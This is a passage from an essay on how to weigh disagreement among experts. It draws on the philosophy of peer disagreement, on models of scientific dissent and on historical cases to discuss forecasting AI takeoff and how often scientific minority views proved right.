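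Elga replied in 2010 that the view should make an exception for itself. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, finds this hard to justify, since philosophers are no more reliable about disagreement than about other hard questions. He argues that a person can rationally follow a principle while doubting it. His example is Modini, a philosophy student who lowers her confidence when better-informed people disagree with her. She then meets students with more expertise who insist that rational people trust only their own minds. She concludes that they are probably right about rationality, but she keeps adjusting her other beliefs when people disagree.

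Modini now holds a belief that she considers irrational, a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Many of them think that akrasia can never be rational, but Christensen disagrees. Someone who learns that they are short of oxygen has a reason to doubt the sum they have just done, while someone who learns only that their belief isn't "authentic" does not. In *Modest epistemology*, Kevin Dorst (2019) likewise argues that akrasia can be rational whenever it is rational to be unsure of one's own rationality.

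Forecasters can mostly leave this dispute to philosophers. Lewis observes that critics of moving toward those who disagree tend to defend a person's right to stand firm, and seldom claim that standing firm makes people more accurate. Forecasters want accuracy, and on questions that resolve quickly they can check whether moving toward other people improves their scores. They can't check this for takeoff, so they have to assume that what works on short-range questions works there too.

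### When experts disagree about method

The diners agree about how to do arithmetic, but experts on takeoff often disagree about what sort of evidence matters. Hanson argued from economic history and Yudkowsky from what a self-improving mind could do. Each considered the other's method a poor guide, so it is hard to say what would have made them peers.

Elga discusses a similar case, in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many connected moral, religious and factual questions. If Ann sets aside everything they dispute, she has little left to judge Beth by. Elga concludes that there may be no fact about how reliable Ann should consider her. Christensen replies that Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the reason to compromise weakens gradually as a disagreement extends to more questions.

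Christensen requires people to move toward someone who disagrees only as far as they have independent reason to consider that person equally reliable. He rejects the rule that people must always give ground unless they have independent reason to think themselves more reliable. Under that rule, one would have to take seriously a man in a tinfoil hat who says Elvis has told him nearly everyone is deluded, because the man disputes anything one might cite against him.

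On that version, Hanson and Yudkowsky could each keep more of their original view than the diners could. But a bystander with no reason to prefer either method is much like Oliver with the oak tree, and should stay somewhere between the two experts without being very confident about where.

The experts' disagreement is also often narrower than it looks. If two diners splitting a bill agree that each share is $42.87 before rounding up to the next dollar, and one still says they each owe $45, Christensen thinks the other may rely on the figure they agree on. Kokotajlo and Erdil likewise needn't set aside everything they know about AI to discuss whether research can keep accelerating without more hardware, and a forecaster can focus on that question too.

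### Counting the same opinion twice

Conciliation can also distort the evidence it depends on, as Lewis shows by extending his example. Adam's estimate is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, but Beatrice has read Lewis's essay, so she averages the two and reports 60%. Charlie arrives, studies the tree, and makes his own estimate of 40%. If he averages it with the two reported numbers, he gets 60%, whereas the three original estimates average 53%. Adam's estimate has counted one and a half times, because Beatrice had already averaged it into hers.

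Relying on other people's opinions becomes a bigger problem as more people do it. In a 2018 conference debate with Lewis, Oliver Habryka warned that people who rely mainly on one another's opinions can produce the kind of cascade seen in market panics. Each person sees a growing consensus and joins it, though few have looked at the evidence.

Lewis recommends that people publish the estimates they reach by their own reasoning and keep the ones they have adjusted toward other people's views mostly for their own decisions. The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 were reading one another's posts as well as METR's report, so some of their new estimates were probably based partly on one another's. The older majority view may have the same problem, since an expert who said "mid-century" in 2022 may have been repeating colleagues.

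### Extreme answers

If the friend had announced that everyone owed $450, more than the entire bill, the first diner could stay at $43 with almost no adjustment. Christensen explains that checking that a share is smaller than the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. The diner's reason for staying at $43 is the reliability of that check, not the distance between the two answers. The case therefore doesn't support a general exception for extreme opinions, which many people would like to apply to anyone who gives a 90% chance of catastrophe.

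Being very sure isn't enough reason to dismiss a disagreement either. Suppose a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and it wins if three numbers printed on it add up to the winning number. You add them, see no match, and are more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. Then your friend adds them and says it won. If she isn't joking, your confidence should fall a lot, because people make adding mistakes far more often than one time in a million, and you are as likely as she is to have made one.

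Christensen (2011) adds a case in which you work out the bill on paper, check it repeatedly with a calculator, and get $43 every time. If your friend claims to have done the same and got $45, you can reasonably suspect a joke or a breakdown. You know you aren't joking, but you can't be as sure about her. Such cases are rare because people using such reliable methods almost never disagree.

Nobody can check a takeoff forecast with a calculator, so neither the majority nor an outlier can claim this exemption. But a forecaster can still look for obvious errors like the $450 answer. For example, people on either side can see that it is a mistake to think AGI is more likely by 2030 than by 2035. Giving a fast takeoff a 90% chance, or a 1% chance, is not a mistake of that kind.

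An AI outlier who also has a long record of strange opinions, such as rejecting most of medicine and economics, deserves less weight, however. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. You know that yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a yes-or-no question, your confidence in your almanac's answer should drop from 98% to about 60%. If the stranger's almanac also contradicts yours on a second, unrelated question, it has an 86% chance of being a bad one, and your confidence in the first answer should recover to about 93%. This reasoning works only if the disagreements are unrelated. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will naturally also disagree with the majority about automation, economic growth and risk, and those are largely the same disagreement.

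### How a novice can choose between experts

All of this assumes that a forecaster can tell who is reliable. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge a subject directly could have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Each is of some use to a forecaster on takeoff, but some are more useful than others.

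Novices often can't tell whether a claim about AI training is true, so arguments are of limited help to them. But they can notice when one side answers an objection and the other keeps avoiding it. Written exchanges are better for this than live debates, where a quick, fluent speaker can seem to be winning without knowing more.

Agreement among experts is easy to find in surveys such as LEAP. Goldman pointed out that extra supporters add little if they would have repeated a leader's opinion whether or not it was true. Beatrice's report raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Lewis also admitted, in his debate with Habryka, that people can adjust their list of experts until they get the result they wanted. A forecaster can guard against this by choosing the groups of experts before looking at their forecasts.

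Credentials are weak evidence of expertise on takeoff, because no qualification certifies it. A doctorate in machine learning shows knowledge of how AI systems work, and a job at a leading laboratory may let someone see new ones early, but neither shows skill at predicting what happens when AI does the research.

People on every side have interests that could bias them. An executive at an AI company gains if investors expect rapid progress, while a professor who has dismissed such predictions for twenty years has a reputation to protect, as does someone who wrote a famous scenario. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses experts as biased, "How are you better?" Showing that one side has a motive to exaggerate helps a forecaster choose only if the other side has less of a motive to do so.

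Track records are in principle the most useful of the five, because a novice can check them without understanding how the expert reached the prediction. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can see whether it happens. No takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters must use records on nearer questions, such as when AI would reach a given score on a benchmark. Even then, they must decide whose record is relevant. Habryka said that on cold fusion he would be torn between trusting an average physicist and a superforecaster who had spent a week on the subject. Lewis was more inclined to trust specialists, but thought the modest course was to follow superforecasters if they had the better record of prediction.

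## The case for holding a minority position

Advocates of conciliation judge disagreeing experts by their track records, their training and how many hold each view, and set aside the evidence in dispute. Defenders of the steadfast response think this leaves out too much. They see no reason why two experts should revise their views equally if one has read the evidence on takeoff correctly and the other has misread it.

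Philosophers who defend steadfast views reject different premises of the conciliatory argument. Permissivists deny that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, at least one has probably made a mistake. Defenders of the total evidence view and the right reasons view reject Independence.

### Counting the evidence as well as the opinions

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two peers who study the same large body of evidence. One gives a hypothesis 80% and the other gives it 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But if 20% is the reasonable response to the evidence, and the person who gave that number saw why, then the other person should have been lower even before they met. Kelly finds it implausible that the two must make equally large changes in that case.

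On Kelly's total evidence view, both people should consider the original evidence along with the fact that one peer put the hypothesis at 80% and the other at 20%. The two opinions roughly offset each other, but the original evidence still counts against the hypothesis. The disagreement gives the person at 20% some reason for doubt, so both should end up between 20% and 50%, though Kelly offers no formula for the exact number.

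He also objects that the equal weight view makes rational belief too easy to achieve. Suppose the evidence warrants 30%, but two peers misjudge it and say 70% and 90%. They meet and settle on the average, 80%. The equal weight view implies that 80% is now the reasonable opinion, although neither peer assessed the evidence competently.

Kelly replies that Elga's argument from a long list of disagreements works only against people who favour their own judgement in every dispute. He holds that people may favour their own judgement only when the evidence actually supports them.

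But both parties to a dispute usually believe that they have read the evidence correctly. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel exactly alike, and denies only that they are equally justified. How useful his view is to a forecaster depends on whether people can tell good reasoning from bad. In his example, suppose that hypotheses with this sort of evidence come true one time in five. If both peers recognise this and settle on 30%, their expected Brier score is 0.17, against 0.25 if they split the difference. If each is convinced that they are right and stays put, their average score is 0.34, which is worse than compromising.

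The total evidence view also gives a lone dissenter less support than it first seems to. As more peers reach their opinions independently, those opinions make up more of the total evidence and eventually outweigh the rest. For someone who disagrees with 300 independent experts, Kelly's advice is nearly the same as Christensen's.

Kelly stresses that the experts must be independent, and borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most Harvard-trained ones rejected it. He couldn't believe this was an accident. When students take their view from a teacher, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion.

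### The right reasons view

A firmer position, called the right reasons view, is that whichever peer judged the shared evidence correctly should keep their opinion, and the other should adopt it. Titelbaum defends this view in *Rationality's Fixed Point* from the premise that akrasia (here, holding an attitude you believe is irrational) is always irrational.

Titelbaum asks what would happen if good evidence could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality. Suppose the rule is that people should believe what a reliable authority tells them, and an authority tells you that nobody should ever believe testimony. If you follow the rule and believe this, you are akratic, meaning that you believe something you also think you shouldn't believe. Titelbaum concludes that the rules of rationality must make an exception for false claims about what rationality requires, however reliable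 the source. A peer who has misread the evidence is making such a claim, because they are wrong about what the evidence supports. If you read the evidence correctly, the peer's mistake doesn't give you sufficient reason to change your mind.

Kelly thinks this goes too far. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, correctly recognises the proof as sound, and becomes practically certain. Respected colleagues then study the proof independently and, one after another, declare it unsound, until the whole profession agrees. They are all wrong, but Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain. If the whole profession's verdict should lower the mathematician's confidence, the first colleague's verdict should have lowered it a little too. Otherwise the mathematician could disregard each colleague in turn and never become less confident.

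Christensen and Dorst reject Titelbaum's premise because they think akrasia can sometimes be rational. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against his conclusion by appealing to the ordinary idea that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

Even if Titelbaum is right, a forecaster can do little with the result. It implies that an expert who has read the evidence correctly should keep their view, but it doesn't help anyone identify that expert. Mathematicians may eventually settle a disagreement by checking the proof line by line, but nobody can yet do the same for the claim that the evidence makes a fast takeoff 60% likely.

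### When the evidence allows more than one answer

Permissivists think that the same evidence can reasonably support a range of opinions. In Kelly's example, two people have identical evidence, but one is 70% confident in a claim and the other is slightly less confident. Both opinions are reasonable, and each person knew beforehand that the other's would be, so it is hard to see why meeting should require them to change their opinions.

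A supporter of equal weight can avoid this result by adopting the uniqueness thesis, which says that any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence rational. Kelly thinks the thesis is false, though he assumes it for the sake of argument when he criticizes equal weight. The thesis implies that everyone should have the same starting probabilities before seeing any evidence, and even many strict Bayesians don't accept that.

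Forecasts of AI takeoff depend heavily on starting probabilities. Suppose two forecasters agree that recent evidence is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if one is not. One started at 5%, because economic history contains nothing like it, and moves to 17%. The other started at 30%, after thinking about what self-improving software could do, and moves to 63%. Both updated correctly, so a permissivist can call both conclusions reasonable if both starting points were reasonable.

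That may defend both forecasters against the charge of irrationality, but it gives neither a reason to expect better accuracy. At most one of 17% and 63% can be close to the rate at which such predictions come true. A forecaster with no reason to think their own starting point is better still has a reason to move toward the other, even if staying put would not be irrational.

### Outsiders and broken incentives

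Yudkowsky's case for trusting one's own judgement is more practical. *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, contrasts share prices with Japan's central bank policy. Thousands of well-equipped traders look for mispriced shares, and any trader who finds one makes money by trading on it, which also corrects the price. An amateur who thinks Microsoft shares are 5% too cheap is therefore almost certainly wrong.

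A single committee sets the Bank of Japan's policy. Its governors earn no bonus if the economy grows, and an outsider who spots a mistake can neither fix it nor profit from it. The mistake can therefore last for years, even if many economists know about it. Yudkowsky thought the bank was creating far too little money, at a cost of trillions of dollars. He reached this view by reading several economists who blogged about monetary policy and deciding which of them to believe.

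Yudkowsky considers choosing between experts much easier than becoming one, just as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race than to win it. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he suggests that a person might substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge of some subject up to twice in a lifetime, after years of work. He considers anyone who counts more than ten such advances a crackpot. About once a year, a person might combine other people's unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them than the standard advice. They can pick a side in an existing dispute between experts much more often.

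He also warns that people who go looking for broken institutions will find them everywhere, and offers himself as an example. When experiments had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find it. He had read attacks on string theory and doubted that theoretical physics was sound enough to predict a new kind of particle, but physicists found the Higgs in the remaining 10% of masses.

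His main success story is also weaker than he thought. Yudkowsky wrote that after the Bank of Japan began printing much more money in 2013, an economy that had been shrinking grew by 2.3%. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling beforehand, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no visible change in the trend, and inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target for years. Barnett doesn't think printing more money was a mistake. But the episode can't show that Yudkowsky had spotted an error worth trillions, and it was one of the book's two main examples of an amateur outdoing the experts.

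In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admires the book. He summarises its argument as saying that a contrarian will usually fail when competing for something many others want, but may succeed where bad incentives stop an institution from acting on what its own experts know. His main criticism is that Yudkowsky may not need such elaborate explanations. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, Aaronson found a single person who could have solved the problem without giving anything up and chose not to.

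Aaronson's summary also shows that an institution's policies can differ from what its insiders believe. If insiders know that a policy is bad but can't change it, the policy is poor evidence of what they think, and an outsider who criticises it may be agreeing with most experts. But takeoff forecasters usually start from experts' survey answers, and the Bank of Japan example doesn't show that those answers are wrong.

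Incentives could still distort the answers, since nobody gains much by being right about takeoff decades from now and a careless survey reply has no consequences. But outliers face the same incentives, and many have an audience that expects a bold forecast. Lewis challenges people who dismiss experts as biased to say how they are any better, and the same challenge applies to outliers. Biased experts may also still be more reliable than amateurs. Drug companies have obvious reasons to exaggerate, but it is easier to produce favourable trial results for a drug that works, so their studies may still be a better guide than an amateur's reading of the evidence. Lewis also thinks that admired contrarians often take radical positions without a good explanation of why the experts would be wrong.

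Yudkowsky could answer that people who disagree with the experts also know how they have trained, what they have read, and how their earlier disagreements turned out. That is a fair point, and conciliatory philosophers would accept all of this as independent evidence of reliability. An outlier on takeoff therefore has to produce that evidence.

One reader of Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky sees bad incentives in everyone but himself. Aaronson replied that such a person needs to be right only a few times to be worth listening to, especially if one can predict which topics they will be right about. That is a good reason to read an outlier's argument, but the outlier would need a better record than that for forecasters to adopt their probability.

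### Why a community needs people who hold out

Another argument for minority positions is that they can help a field as a whole. If every researcher worked only on the most promising theory, nobody would find out whether the others were better. The philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten researchers have a 60% chance of solving a problem by the favoured method, and nine would have a 59% chance. If the tenth instead tries an unpopular method with a 10% chance of success, and the two efforts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to about 63%.

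If researchers each choose the method most likely to succeed, they will all choose the same one. Kitcher noticed that ambition can spread them across different methods, because someone who wants credit may prefer a less promising method with few rivals. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science encourages a good division of labour in this way, by giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

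Kevin Zollman's models add learning. In the version he published in 2007, scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They repeat the following steps:

1. Each scientist starts with some probability that the new method is better.
2. Those above 50% try the new method, and the rest use the old one.
3. Everyone sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
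4. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule, then chooses again.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose the old method works half the time and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%, so everyone ought to switch. Five laboratories are arranged in a ring, and each one that tries the new method makes ten attempts. The table shows an unlucky first round, with only 13 successes in 30 attempts. The last two columns give each laboratory's updated probability, first if all five share their results, then if each sees only its own results and those of its two neighbours.

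| Laboratory | Starting probability | Successes | If all share | If only neighbours share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 3 of 10 | 19% | 10% |
| B | 30% | did not try | 8% | 16% |
| C | 60% | 6 of 10 | 23% | 77% |
| D | 45% | did not try | 14% | 45% |
| E | 70% | 4 of 10 | 32% | 17% |

When all five laboratories share their results, each one's confidence in the new method falls below 50%, and they all abandon it even though it is better. Using the old method produces no evidence about the new one, so they never switch back. Each laboratory has reasoned correctly from the evidence it saw. With these numbers, a first round this bad happens about 5% of the time.

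When only neighbours share results, C sees only its own six successes and carries on. If C gets six out of ten again, D rises to 65% and joins in, and the new method has a chance to spread. In Zollman's simulations, communities arranged in a ring settled on the better method more often than fully connected ones, but took longer.

In a 2010 paper, Zollman showed that stubbornness can have the same effect as limited communication. If E had started at 95%, it would have fallen only to 79% after seeing all 30 results, and would have kept trying the new method. But a community whose members are both stubborn and poorly connected may never reach agreement, so Zollman concluded that disagreement helps only if it eventually ends. In later simulations, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of conditions, mainly when groups and samples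 are small and the two methods are hard to tell apart.

Takeoff research fits the model imperfectly. In the model, each attempt yields data about which method is better, whereas someone who spends ten years developing the case for a sudden takeoff may produce arguments and early indicators but few direct tests. The benefits of holding a minority position are therefore less certain than in medicine.

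### Pursuing a view without believing it

Zollman's community succeeds because somebody keeps testing the new method. In his model only believers do this, but a funder could get the same result by paying a sceptic. Kitcher's tenth researcher can likewise accept that the unpopular method has only a 10% chance of working and still be right to devote a career to it. These models justify pursuing a minority view by working on it, looking for evidence and stating its best case, but they don't justify believing it.

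Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, makes a similar distinction. She argues that scientists should be much more tolerant of theories that their journals ignore, because ridicule has delayed important research, as it did with continental drift. Tolerating a theory, as she defines it, means at least not interfering with research based on it, and applies only to theories a person doesn't already accept. She gives the example of researchers who took seriously centuries of sailors' stories about glowing "milky" seas, searched old satellite data, and found support for them. They could have run that search while giving the stories a low probability.

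In practice, people find it hard to pursue an idea without believing it. Lewis concedes that few people may be able to spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail, and that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident. If so, a forecaster should expect the people who have worked longest on an unusual theory of takeoff to overestimate its probability, and should discount their estimates but make full use of their research. The same applies to someone who has spent years developing the case that takeoff will never happen.

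### What a third party gains from steadfast experts

Experts who keep their minority positions help forecasters who combine expert opinions. In the earlier example, nine experts say 10% and one says 90%, so the average is 18%. If all ten discuss the question and move to 18% before anyone surveys them, the average stays the same, but a forecaster who sees only the final answers can't tell that anyone disagreed. The original answers show that one expert has a very different argument, which the forecaster can then examine.

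Experts can hold firm to an opinion they didn't form independently. The Oxford and Harvard philosophers Cohen describes were steadfast, but many of them were repeating their teachers. A forecaster should ask experts how they arrived at their estimates as well as whether they have since changed them.

### Whether a forecaster should hold out

A forecaster who isn't defending a theory can't justify ignoring other people's views by appealing to the division of labour. They can contribute to the debate by publishing a separate estimate based on their own reasoning. Their all-things-considered estimate has to be accurate, and nobody else learns anything when they stubbornly refuse to adjust it.

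Forecasters may have good reasons to stay far from a group's median. They may know something the group didn't. For example, a forecaster who has read METR's November report has evidence that the LEAP panel lacked in May. The group's answers may also all come from a few sources. Christensen could accept both reasons, because neither depends on the forecaster's own view of takeoff being right.

A minority position is harder to justify when the forecaster has the same evidence as the experts but thinks they have misread it. Kelly's view allows for this, but the forecaster needs some sign that they can recognise their own good reasoning. They can look for one in their record on shorter-range AI questions. Suppose they had felt sure of their analysis in 90% of the disagreements where they turned out to be closer to the truth than the group, and in 60% of those where the group was closer. Feeling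 sure then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise their probability of being closer to the truth from 50% to 60%. If they felt sure 90% of the time in both cases, the feeling gives no evidence about who is closer, and they should give their own reading of the takeoff arguments no more weight than an equally reliable expert's.

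## How often minority positions in science proved right

Many forecasters have no such record, for themselves or for the expert whose view they are weighing. They can start instead from a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases. The closest cases are scientific disputes in which a few people disagreed with most of their field. A minority position counts as having proved right if the field later accepted it on the evidence.

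### Two different probabilities

Scientific majorities have been wrong before, as people who defend outliers often point out, but a majority is usually more likely to be wrong than any particular dissenter is to be right. Suppose a majority view has a 3% chance of being wrong, and three rival theories contradict both it and one another. At most one rival can be true, so their chances add up to 3%, an average of 1% each, or less if the truth may be something nobody has proposed yet.

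Someone who correctly doubted the old theory of malaria could still easily have backed the wrong replacement. Doctors since the ancient Greeks had wrongly blamed the disease on bad air, but the followers of Louis Pasteur were also wrong to insist that a bacterium caused it. The French physician Alphonse Laveran had seen a different kind of microbe in patients' blood and proposed that mosquitoes carried it. According to Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind*, Laveran's fiercest critics were Pasteur's followers, not the believers in bad air.

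*Challenging dominant physics paradigms* describes numerous critics of relativity, quantum theory and other established physics, each with an alternative. Many have university posts and mainstream publications, and some have Nobel Prizes. Where their alternatives contradict one another, most must be wrong even if orthodox physics is wrong too. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), by a physicist, similarly argues that even if the establishment has occasionally laughed at a genius, it doesn't follow that the people it laughs at are likely to be right.

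### Counting failed majorities

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a rough count of failed majorities in Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* He wanted to know how seriously a non-specialist should take the possibility that climate scientists are nearly all mistaken, so he looked for other fields that had gone badly wrong. A failure had to meet four conditions:

1. It happened after 1900.
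2. It concerned one of the fundamental theories of a whole field.
3. Scientists stubbornly refused to listen to a well-known correct alternative, which a large group of mostly outsiders was promoting.
4. Everyone now agrees that the scientists were wrong.

Alexander found three major scientific theories that failed: Lysenkoism, the theory of heredity that the Soviet government imposed in place of genetics; Freudian psychoanalysis; and the strong form of behaviorism, which denied that thoughts and emotions exist. He guessed that about fifty fields were as important as these, each with room for about five major theories over the century, which makes 250 chances to fail and a failure rate of 1.2%. He suspected three more failures that nobody had yet exposed, which raised the rate to 2.4%. Allowing that he might have noticed only half of the unexposed failures raised it to 3.6%.

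The figure of 250 theories is a guess, and the failure rate depends heavily on it. With 100 major theories, nine failures would be 9%, and with 500 they would be 1.8%. The count of failures is also doubtful. One commenter observed that two of the three failures came from a field Alexander knows particularly well. Psychology and psychiatry account for only ten of his 250 theories, so by his count the failure rate is 20% there and about 0.4% everywhere else. Psychology may be that much worse, as he suggests, but a geologist making the same list might have thought of more failures in geology.

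His third condition also excludes many of the most relevant cases. Continental drift probably wouldn't qualify, because its early supporters were a scattered minority of scientists rather than a large outside movement. The count measures how often an entire field dismisses what many outsiders are telling it, and majorities must be wrong more often than that, at least for a while.

Philosophers have debated whether most scientific theories end up discarded. Those who think so usually cite a list of famous abandoned theories, such as the twelve that the philosopher Larry Laudan compiled in 1981. Mizrahi objected in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* that nobody can generalize from examples chosen because they failed. He searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for theories and theoretical entities, found 1,046 entries, and drew 40 at random.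 Scientists still accept 32, have abandoned three and are still debating five.

Three out of 40 is 7.5%, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. Random selection is an improvement, but reference books are selective. They seldom include theories that failed quickly, and they are certain to include "atom" and "molecule", which nobody now disputes. Mizrahi's sorting is also debatable, because it puts jumping genes among the debated entries even though Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them.

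In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) makes the strongest claim in the majority's favour. He argues that scientists have never had to abandon a claim once at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a fact, provided they form a large, international and diverse community. He adds in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* that new instruments have repeatedly confirmed what such communities already believed. Microscopes revealed molecules with the structures chemists had worked out, and geologists can now measure the continents moving.

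This is hard to check, because hardly anyone polled scientists in the past. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) points out that committees or gatekeepers normally announce a scientific consensus without measuring opinion across the field. Vickers counts the old opposition to continental drift as an overturned view, so on his account it must have failed one of the tests. But nobody knows what percentage of geologists in 1930 would have called fixed continents a fact. Someone who knows how a dispute ended may too easily decide that the losing majority was under 95%, or not diverse enough. Even zero failures in 100 independent cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

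Medicine has much better data, because randomized trials regularly test what doctors already do. Researchers call it a medical reversal when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than a simpler or older alternative. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* examined 3,017 trials, mostly from 2003 to 2017. Of the 1,644 that tested established practices, 396 (24%) were reversals. Later systematic reviews confirmed 209 of these, or about 13% of the trials of established practices. Most of the others had an inconclusive review or none.

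*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established cancer practices between 2009 and 2018, or about 13%.

These rates are much higher than Alexander's, partly because a medical practice is narrower than a field's fundamental theory. Researchers also tend to run expensive trials on practices they already have reason to doubt, so the rates don't apply to medicine as a whole. That may make them a better comparison for outlier forecasts, since informed people also already doubt the majority view on takeoff. But the reviews counted failed practices and did not record who had doubted those practices beforehand, or whether the doubters had been right about what to do instead.

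### Why lists of mavericks give no success rate

In Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists whom their colleagues mocked and later honoured. He gave full credit to two. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space for thirty years, and geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz's theory of a gigantic ancient flood for decades. He gave half credit to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose work on collapsing stars the astronomer Arthur Eddington attacked while other leading physicists quietly supported it, and to Ernst Chladni, who convinced most scientists within about ten years that meteorites come from space.

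The other six didn't fit the story. Svante Arrhenius's examiners disliked his thesis on charged particles in solution, but when he sent it to the world's leading chemists, one of them travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him. Other scientists confirmed the Doppler effect within a few years. Francis Crick and James Watson were on the list even though their entry said nobody had ridiculed them. About a third of the ten fit, and other scientists in their fields typically accepted their ideas in about ten years.

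Bill Beatty, who compiled the list, published a reply, and Alexander answered it. Beatty had already admitted attaching the wrong story to the inventors of the transistor. Even if they settled every entry, they would not learn how often dissenters succeed, because a list of successful dissenters leaves out those who were just as confident but wrong.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by its successful members. Suppose that over a century 1,000 scientists reject a majority view, and 20 of them are right. Historians remember half of the successes and 1% of the failures. Readers then hear of about ten people from each group and conclude that a dissenter has an even chance of being right, when the true rate is 2%.

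Books about scientific rebels can be biased toward those whose ideas were later accepted. Was Darwin Wrong's review of *Rebels, Mavericks, and Heretics in Biology* noted that scientists apparently had to rebel first and win acceptance afterwards to be included. The editors seemed to regard only four of their subjects as unsuccessful. *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* has the opposite bias, because its compiler collected only beliefs that never caught on. Comparing the lengths of two such lists would show which kind of story people prefer to collect.

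Larger datasets don't solve the problem either. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, searched more than four million articles for sentences that signal disagreement, such as those describing a finding as contrary to earlier studies. They found the most disagreement in the social sciences and the least in physics and mathematics, but they did not track who turned out to be right. No random sample of scientific dissenters exists. To build one, researchers would have to record minority claims, including unremarkable ones, while their fields were still arguing about them, then wait several decades to see which proved right.

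Some apparent dissenters also turn out to share the majority view. In 2009 Alexander thought scientists were ignoring how many published findings fail to replicate. A later poll found that 90% of scientists called this a crisis and 3% said it wasn't. He concluded that whenever he had tried to defy a consensus, he had been wrong, a few years ahead of most scientists, or mistaken about what they believed. He admitted that this made his faith in consensus hard to refute, because he could excuse any past error by saying that scientists had since corrected it.

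### Six disputes compared

Nobody can calculate a success rate directly, so the table instead compares three dissenters who proved right with three who proved wrong. It gives the approximate number of years from the first prominent claim to the point where most of the field considered the matter settled.

| Claim | Early evidence | Mechanism | Standing of proposer | Later evidence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
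| Continents drift (Wegener, 1912) | Matching coastlines, rocks and fossils | Suggested forces were far too weak | Meteorologist | Ocean-floor surveys supported it | 50–55 |
| A giant flood carved Washington's scablands (Bretz, 1923) | Huge dry channels and gravel deposits | No known source for the water at first | Geologist | Geologists traced the water to a glacial lake | 30–40 |
| Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers (Warren and Marshall, 1982) | Bacteria in patients' stomachs | Infection, though many doubted bacteria could live in acid | Pathologist and junior doctor | Antibiotics cured ulcers | 10–12 |
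| Water has a dense, syrupy form called polywater (1960s) | Strange properties in very thin tubes | Water molecules linked in chains | Prominent Soviet chemist | Chemists found impurities in the samples | About 10 |
| Nuclear fusion can occur at room temperature (Fleischmann and Pons, 1989) | Reports of excess heat, with few details | None that fitted nuclear physics | Eminent electrochemist | Nearly all attempts to repeat it failed | 1–2 |
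| Drugs cause AIDS, and HIV does not (Duesberg, 1987) | Long delay between infection and illness | Damage from drug use | Leading molecular biologist | Screening donated blood prevented cases | 5–10 |

Lists that measure the wait until a prize exaggerate how long vindication takes. Bretz received geology's Penrose Medal in 1979, 56 years after his first paper, and Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize 23 years after proposing their theory, but their fields had accepted the claims well before then.

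In these six famous cases, several popular signs of a good dissenter appear among both those who proved right and those who proved wrong, so they are poor predictors of success. The cases can't show that any other feature does predict success, because they were chosen with their outcomes known.

High standing in a field has not reliably distinguished the dissenters who proved right. Alfred Wegener was an outsider to geology, and Barry Marshall was still in training. Among those who proved wrong, Peter Duesberg belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences, and Martin Fleischmann was one of the most respected electrochemists of his day. Enfascination's *Never too smart to be very wrong* adds the physicist Ernst Mach, who rejected atoms, and the statistician Ronald Fisher, who denied that smoking causes lung cancer. Hook points out in *Scientific Dissent* that eminent dissenters often work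 outside the subject that made them eminent. The chemist Linus Pauling had no expertise in nutrition when he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, and trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. However, a rule of discounting dissenters who work outside their own subject would have excluded Wegener.

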